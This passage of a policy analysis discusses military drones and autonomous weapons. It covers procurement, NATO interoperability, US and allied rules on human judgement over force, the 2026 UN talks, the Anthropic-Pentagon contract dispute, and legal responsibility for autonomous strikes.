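The Air Force buys the aircraft and their autonomy software separately (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*), which makes this mix easier to change. The government owns the architecture that connects the two, so switching to a better program from another firm does not necessarily require a new aircraft. In February 2026 the Air Force reported that the architecture worked on aircraft from several makers (U.S. Air Force, 2026, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*). Shield AI and RTX can use it to install their programs on the Fury and the Vengeance. European programmes are also adding autonomy software to their prototypes, according to Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*.

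Allies also need to share drones and their data. A NATO standard, STANAG 4586, defines five levels at which one force can use another's drone:

1. It receives the drone's data through someone else.
2. It receives the data directly.
3. It also controls the camera or other payload.
4. It controls the drone in flight.
5. It also launches and lands the drone.

The drone company might need only level 2 with an allied unit across the road, which would let its reviewers see a vehicle from a second angle. Level 4 would let the company take over an allied drone whose crew had come under fire, but the company's pilots would first have to train on that type of drone.

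A drone can be compatible with other systems without being useful. The Shadow's manufacturer designed it so that an Apache crew could take control of it in flight, but crews had little interest in using it. Armed forces should therefore test a shared standard in joint missions and count how often the partners use the connection.

### Which jobs shrink and which grow

The US Army is reducing its crewed aviation. It is cutting 6,500 aviation jobs over two years, Steckler wrote in May 2026. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack* reports that the Army has cut pilot posts and half the Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade. Poland, by contrast, is modernising its attack helicopters.

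Demand is growing for drone operators and for people who can label images, test updates and modify equipment near the front. In *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*, the training chief of the Special Forces told Tucker (2026) that autonomy demands more than drone pilots and mechanics. The Army has created a career path for robotics technicians but, as Steckler notes, assigns them only to brigades and larger formations. A brigade has several thousand soldiers, so a company whose detector fails might have to compete with many other units for a technician's time.

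The Apache and Shadow squadrons also show what can happen when drone crews have low status. The drone operators were enlisted soldiers with less training than the helicopter crews, and they also had to do menial jobs. Their platoon leaders did not need experience operating drones. The two groups trained in different states, Arizona and Alabama, so they had already learned separate habits when they met.

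Steckler wants officers who know the systems to lead the drone platoons, with technical specialists and carefully selected soldiers under them. He would also pay departing helicopter pilots to move to drones, since they already know how to share airspace and make quick tactical decisions. That seems sensible, though a good pilot may not be good at watching several machines that seldom need help. The Army could test candidates on a long simulated shift with a few planted errors and select those who still catch errors near the end.

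Training capacity is small for such a large change. The Army's attack drone course, the Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course, lasts three weeks and had 28 soldiers in its August 2025 class. If it ran all year with classes of that size, fewer than 500 people would graduate. Ukraine has more than 30 schools and centres for drone operators, and the head of one school says some skills are impossible to teach in a month. Terminal guidance shortens flight training, but operators still need time to learn the conditions in which the guidance fails.

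Ryseff recommends putting prototype machines into exercises early, so that people learn from experience how the machines behave. He prefers this to having the software explain its reasoning, because experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people more likely to defer to an AI without making the team more accurate.

He also wants buyers to choose AI that is good at what people do badly. Suppose soldiers find 80 of 100 roadside bombs. One detector finds 70, all of which the soldiers would have found anyway. Another finds only 15, but all of them are among the 20 that the soldiers miss. The first adds nothing, while the second raises the team's total to 95. A buyer whose contract rewards only the detector's own score would get the wrong one. Real detectors will find some of the same bombs as soldiers, so the buyer has to test the detector and the soldiers together.

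As long as the company relies on a mix of piloted and autonomous drones, the commander should keep up manual practice flights, even in months when the automation works well. If the pilots lost so much skill that they hit only 50 percent of the time on clear days, piloted drones would never do better than autonomous ones, with or without jamming. The company would then have nothing to fall back on when the enemy found a way to fool the software.

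### The "AI-first" strategy and the new command

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force in all its parts. The strategy, as quoted by Steckler, calls for "re-imagining" and "re-inventing" how the military operates, not just adding AI to existing ways of working. The Pentagon set up seven leading projects, including Swarm Forge, which pairs combat units with technology firms to find and test new ways of fighting with AI. It also judged that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. In terms of the three choices, the strategy is close to the case for moving quickly to autonomous mass, though Swarm Forge could also help buyers learn which mix works.

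Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to speed up purchases. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said when he announced it, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. He wants the command to have "service-like authorities" so that it can combine buying with operations. Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's innovation unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command. The team will test a way of buying in which operators work directly with entrepreneurs and units near the front get more say over money (Vincent).

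A November 30 memo from West and Strasiser set the next deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate a commander |
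| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Those powers may fall short of the purchasing and service-like powers that the Pentagon is due to discuss with Congress.

Each service will set up its own component of the Autonomous Warfare Command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on October 1 and told its acquisition chief to put one office in charge of buying priority autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

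A command with its own powers could avoid Replicator's dependence on the services' budgets and contracts. It could also repeat the mistake of treating drones as a separate arm if it buys them without enough input from the infantry, tank and fighter units that will fight beside them. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more than the United States. This encourages buying cheap drones, but a drone that costs half as much and hits a third as often costs 50% more per hit.

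Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) is more specific about proportions. It calls for 20 percent of the army's fighting power to come from crewed platforms, 40 percent from reusable systems such as drones that survive several missions, and 40 percent from weapons used once, including shells, missiles and attack drones. Manufacturers and trainers can plan around these targets, but the best proportions depend on jamming and other countermeasures, so the army will have to revise them as those change.

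Australia is starting with a smaller order. In December 2025 it announced about A$1.4 billion for the Ghost Bat, including six more aircraft and work on a later version. A small fleet limits the loss if the design disappoints and lets crews practise before a larger purchase, but it would be of limited use in a war that began before the larger purchase arrived.

In 2025, NATO's members agreed to aim to adopt new technology within 24 months. That would be far quicker than the 12 years GAO found for major US weapons, but an enemy that changed its methods every 8 weeks could still do so 13 times before the equipment arrived. Contracts therefore need to let the armed forces change the software and order sizes after signing, and to pay for the trials that follow.

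## Setting the rules for delegating the use of force

The drone company's commander still needs written rules on which decisions her crews may leave to the drones. She can use the error rates from the trials to see in which situations the drones are likely to go wrong. Whether she may use the drones in those situations depends on the law, her country's policy and her orders.

### What the law requires of an attack

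The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever the weapon. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, although it accepts many of the rules as binding custom. Three of them matter most here:

- *Distinction*: attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at military targets.
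- *Proportionality*: they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precautions*: they must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

Proportionality, which requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, depends most on context. Attacking a tank parked beside a clinic may be lawful if the tank is about to break through a defensive line, but not if it has run out of fuel. A detector output of "armoured vehicle, 95 percent" measures neither the harm nor the advantage. Distinction is closer to a recognition problem when the target is a tank, but not when it is a person, because the law protects a surrendering soldier who is still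 in uniform. Carrying out the duty to call off an attack depends on communications, because a jammed drone cannot receive the order.

The preface to Williams and Scharre's volume notes that the law does not prohibit armed forces from delegating functions to autonomous systems in general. It does ban weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. For other weapons, including autonomous ones, lawfulness depends on where and how someone uses them. For example, using a Harpy to hunt radars is easier to justify far out at sea, where most large radars belong to warships, than near a civilian airport.

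The company's error rates therefore have legal consequences. In the earlier example with snow and 10 targets among 1,000 objects, only 4 percent of the detector's alerts were correct. A commander who let drones attack on those alerts could hardly claim to distinguish between targets and civilian objects. She could still use the detector to choose which images a person looks at. Her rules might allow it to flag vehicles in snow but not to select targets.

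The law sets no maximum error rate, and lawyers disagree about the right standard. Some would compare the machine with soldiers in the same position, so a machine that made fewer mistakes could be the more lawful choice. Others point out that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people, and conclude that a person has to judge proportionality however well the machine performs. On either view, the commander has to know enough about how the machine is likely to behave to make a judgement before launching it.

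### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It grew out of the working group that Scharre led. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

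The directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

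The directive does not require a person to approve each target. US officials have described the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. That flexibility makes sense in a document that covers both missile-defence guns and attack drones, but it leaves open how much the person must know, how recently they must have checked, and whether choosing an area is enough. Because the directive is a policy and not a statute, a defence secretary can change it without Congress.

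The directive treats a weapon as only semi-autonomous if it engages individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Three tanks at a junction are clearly a specific group, but it is much less clear whether "any armoured vehicle on this 40 km road" is one. If it is, a drone that chooses its own target along the road could avoid the senior review.

Software such as Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons, so it falls outside the definition however much it influences the decision. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous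 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive over rewriting it completely. An update could settle what counts as a specific group without changing the rest, but covering target lists would require a much broader directive.

### The Senate panel's rules

On June 10, 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed framework in its draft of the same bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that it would put the existing review process into law and require autonomous weapons to:

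- allow people to supervise them, and to intervene or stop them
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft forbids using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but does not ban AI from nuclear targeting. Despite these restrictions, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

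The requirement to allow supervision is hard to meet when communications are jammed. Read strictly, it would forbid the company's drones from finishing an attack without a link, unless they fall outside the definition because a pilot has already selected the target. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems are robust, and the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

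These rules were not yet law in early December. The Senate bill had gone onto the calendar in June, and on December 8 the House and Senate each released a version of the defence bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two versions still differed. Congress can change or drop the panel's rules before it passes a final text.

### British and NATO policy

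Britain's standard is similarly flexible. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could provide this by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. A British commander could therefore send a drone beyond radio contact if the limits she set were strict enough for the circumstances.

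NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. Governability includes the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles give allies a shared vocabulary, but each country decides how to apply them. In a joint operation, one ally may therefore forbid an attack that another allows.

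### The UN talks of 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention (*Rolling text*, 2025). The word "identify" could narrow the definition, because a maker might argue that a weapon falls outside it if a person identifies the target.

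The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and autonomous weapons that deliberately target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Both bans would probably allow the company's drones as long as a pilot picked each target vehicle, but a detector that chose its own targets in snow might well count as unpredictable.

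The ICRC's main reason, given in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. That is a fair description of a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, but less so of a missile-defence gun, whose operator has a good idea of what it will shoot at.

In November, at a review conference in Geneva, most governments taking part wanted to begin negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to doing so. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker during the final night. A "protocol" became an "instrument". At 2 a.m. the instrument still included "prohibitions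 and restrictions", but Russia objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. the phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most other governments replied that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind.

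The Swiss hosts called the result a "significant step forward", and the experts now have a mandate to write something specific. But Russia and the United States can each block a binding text again in 2028. Løvold concludes that supporters will have to seek a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could bind its members sooner, but the countries developing the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

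### Three places for human judgement

Most of these policies let commanders choose when a person exercises judgement. The person can approve each target, set limits before launch, or watch the system and stop it if necessary.

| Place for judgement | What the person can take into account | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each target | This vehicle and what is around it now | Takes time and needs a link until approval | A pilot locks a drone on to a tank |
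| Limiting area, time and type of target | What is likely to be there during the mission | The situation may change after launch | A weapon hunts radars over open sea for an hour |
| Supervising with power to stop | What the system is doing, if the display shows it | The person may notice too late, or lose the link | An operator watches a ship's missile-defence gun |

NATO's targeting process places much of the judgement before launch. It has six phases:

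1. The commander sets objectives and limits.
2. Staff find possible targets and check that they are lawful and useful.
3. They compare weapons and estimate civilian harm.
4. The commander approves targets and assigns forces.
5. The unit plans and carries out the attack, checking the target again where it can.
6. Staff assess the result.

In Williams and Scharre's volume, Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine officer and legal researcher, uses this process to argue that people can keep control of an autonomous weapon even if nobody steers it at the end, because they have decided the legal and ethical questions at each stage before it takes off. This is a good answer to the claim that a person must always give the final command to attack. But the people in the early phases can rely on outdated information, as they did before the Minab strike, and even a correct decision becomes less reliable with time.

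How fast it does so determines how strict the limits should be. Suppose that something the planners don't know about, such as a group of refugees arriving, happens along a 10 km stretch of road once every two hours on average. If such events come at random, and half as often on a stretch half as long, the chance of at least one during a mission of length $t$ is

$$1-e^{-t/T}$$

where $T$ is the average time between events on that stretch. All figures are illustrative.

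| Stretch of road | 20 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.3% | 8% | 39% | 86% |
| 2.5 km | 0.07% | 2% | 12% | 39% |

The company's drone needs about twenty seconds for terminal guidance, so letting it finish an attack without a link is much easier to justify than letting it search alone for an hour. Restricting the area also helps, since searching 2.5 km for four hours carries the same risk as searching 10 km for one.

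Built-in limits can matter a great deal once nobody can recall a weapon. CNAS compares two cyber weapons that spread far beyond their targets. Stuxnet, aimed at Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries in 2010, but its safeguards prevented damage there. Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage. A drone needs comparable limits on where, when and what it can attack.

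### Meaningful human command

Many campaigners and governments say that people must keep *meaningful human control* over the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object that "control" suggests steering a machine closely, which becomes impractical as machines become more capable and each person directs more of them. They propose that armed forces aim for meaningful human command instead.

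Their model is mission command, in which a leader explains what she wants to achieve and how much risk she accepts, then lets subordinates decide how to do it. In Australian doctrine, which they follow, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and her work is to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out her orders. If this model were applied to machines, the commander would set the purpose, roles and constraints, then monitor the mission without directing every step.

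This describes well how one person can direct many drones, and makes clear that she stays responsible for them. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order. If a lieutenant has orders to stop armour on a road and finds tanks carrying wounded prisoners, he knows his commander did not mean those tanks. A drone with the same order has only the target description its makers gave it. Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they find that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. They illustrate the proposal with an invented scenario but do not test it.

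The company can adopt the idea for some functions and not others. Its commander might tell the drones to "search this stretch and save battery" and let them choose the route. She should keep specific limits on attacks, because her intent there depends on facts the drones cannot recognise.

### An example rule for the company

A rule for the company could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

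1. *Targets.* Crews may attack only armoured vehicles, and a named pilot must identify each one. The detector may flag a vehicle but may not select it.
2. *Area and time.* The permission covers one 10 km stretch and expires after four hours. Before renewing it, the commander asks scouts about civilian movement.
3. *Checks.* The pilot needs a live picture and one other recent source, such as a scout's report. The detector's label does not count as the second source.
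4. *Lock-on.* The lock must hold for two seconds, with the drone no more than 500 metres from the vehicle.
5. *Link lost before lock-on.* The drone may not attack. It holds its course for up to 60 seconds to regain the link, then flies to a landing point away from buildings.
6. *Link lost after lock-on.* The drone may continue towards the chosen vehicle for up to 20 seconds. If it loses the vehicle, or the tracked object suddenly changes shape or position, it turns away to an empty area that the crew chose before launch.
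7. *Stopping.* Anyone in the crew may cancel an attack while the link works. After a suspected strike on the wrong object, all attacks stop until the commander has reviewed the recording.
8. *Versions and records.* Crews fly only software that has passed the agreed trials, and save the pilot's name, the images and the time of each decision.

The four-hour permission is acceptable, despite the unexpected events listed in the table, because a pilot still checks each vehicle seconds before the drone commits to it. If drones chose their own targets, the same permission would be reckless on this road.

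The fifth point has the biggest drawback. If jamming cuts the link before lock-on in 30 of 100 approaches, the company loses all 30 attacks. If the drones instead attacked whatever the detector flagged, and one object in ten was a target, the earlier figures suggest that 30 strikes would hit about 9 armoured vehicles and 21 other things in snow, and about 20 armoured vehicles and 10 other things in clear air. The other things would include sheds, wrecks and civilian cars.

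The commander could relax the rule where conditions differ. If observers were watching a short, fenced stretch and knew it held no civilians, she might let a drone search it alone for ten minutes. She should make that decision before the mission, not in response to jamming.

### Speed and the risk of a "flash war"

Losing 30 attacks might be acceptable on this road, but a slow decision during a missile attack could result in the loss of a ship. ARI, the advocacy group that proposed the model cards, observes that the cases for and against full autonomy rest on the same facts. Autonomy is most useful when communication links fail and time is short, but nobody can correct a mistake under those conditions.

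Scharre worries about speed mainly when both sides use fast machines. In *Army of None* he described a possible "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped push US share prices down about 9 percent within minutes before they mostly recovered. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can halt a war between two countries' machines. A patrol drone might misread a manoeuvre and fire, the other side's drones might fire back, and the exchange could spread before any leader knew it had begun.

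A simple calculation shows how speed affects escalation. Suppose each side responds to every attack with $r$ times the force it just faced. After $n$ responses, the force is $r^n$ times the original. If machines respond every 2 seconds, there are 30 responses in a minute.

| Each answer uses | After 1 minute, machines answering every 2 seconds | After 1 minute, officers needing 45 seconds for each answer |
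|---|---|---|
| 10% more force ($r=1.1$) | 17 times the original | 1.1 times |
| 10% less force ($r=0.9$) | 4% of the original | 90% |

Fast machines make a mild tendency to escalate much more dangerous, but they can also make an exchange die down quickly. The outcome depends as much on the rules for responding as on speed. But each side keeps its rules secret, so neither can be sure that the other's machines would de-escalate.

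Defenders of fast systems reply that an enemy will not wait for a human decision, and that missile-defence guns have fired automatically for decades without starting a war. They can add that destroying a machine is less provocative than killing a crew. After Iran shot down an uncrewed US surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but then called it off, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

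That example also supports the opposite view, because Trump had hours to change his mind. A wargame at the research organisation RAND supports that view too. Wong and colleagues reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game with an invented crisis is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that people in charge of such systems can fail to foresee escalation.

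A reasonable compromise is to let machines intercept incoming weapons at full speed, but require a person's approval before they fire at whoever launched them or extend the fighting to a new area. This slows counter-attacks somewhat, and it works less well if the launchers will move before a person can respond.

ARI proposes a more general limit, under which Congress would require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The 5 seconds would fit easily within the drone company's 45, but its analyst needs about 20 seconds to identify a vehicle. The minimum would therefore prevent purely reflexive approval but would not ensure a proper check. CNAS expects the pressure on any such limit to grow, because defenders will need more autonomy against large swarms and people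 will be less able to supervise it.

Scharre nevertheless argues that slow purchasing, bureaucracy and cultures that resist change hold back military AI more than such rules do. He says armed forces need rules because they want their weapons to work as intended.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic, whose Claude model is used within Maven, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

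In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later officials ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

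The Pentagon's central point is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). It also wants the most capable models to stay ahead of competitors. Supporters can add that elected governments should decide how to fight within the law, and that a commander could not plan around a different list of prohibitions from every supplier.

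Amodei has warned about weapons that choose on their own whom to kill. Anthropic's limit matters because existing law does not ban such weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and it can act on that knowledge by refusing to sell the model for a particular use. But a prohibition on "lethal autonomous warfare" has the same problem of definition as Directive 3000.09, because the phrase alone does not make clear whether it covers a model that ranks targets for a person to approve.

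Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk under a 2018 purchasing law. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

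The appeals court ruled only on whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not on whether autonomous weapons are safe or what limits they need. The ruling may affect those limits, because other firms now know that refusing the Pentagon can get them excluded. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If suppliers stop setting limits, the directive and any law Congress passes will matter more.

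### Who answers for a failure

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, jamming cuts the drone's link, its target lock then shifts from an armoured vehicle to a bus, and it kills the passengers. A machine cannot stand trial, but four parties might have to answer for the deaths.

The pilot is unlikely to have committed a crime if he followed the rule and the vehicle he chose was a lawful target. War crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. He would face a much greater legal risk if he had locked on without looking.

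The commander answers for her own decisions. If she sent the drones out in snow after reading that the tracker often slipped in those conditions, prosecutors could use the test report as evidence that she knew the danger. The separate doctrine of command responsibility fits less well because it covers leaders who failed to act when they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

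The developer has more legal protection than a carmaker. Anderson and Matsumura note in Williams and Scharre's volume that fear of liability may hold back civilian self-driving vehicles, but that defence contractors have legal protection. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, a contractor can avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A model card that lists known failures would therefore help the manufacturer as well as its customer.

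The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and must pay compensation for them. But if everyone took reasonable precautions and the tracker still failed, there may have been no violation, and any payment to the families would be voluntary. Rebecca Crootof, who contributed to the 2015 volume, argued in "War Torts" (2016) that autonomous weapons could cause terrible harm without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed holding states liable for such harm, similar to civil liability for accidents. That would give victims a better chance of compensation and governments a financial reason to buy safer systems. But states would have to agree to this, and many would resist paying for lawful mistakes.

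All four depend on evidence of what happened. In the 2015 volume, Tom Keeley, the founder of a decision-software firm, proposed systems whose decisions an investigator can trace. Tracing decisions is harder with a neural network, but the company can still record the pilot's image at lock-on, the software version, the time the link failed and the orders in force. From these records, an investigator could tell whether the pilot chose badly, the tracker slipped off the target, or the commander sent the drone into conditions it had never been tested in.
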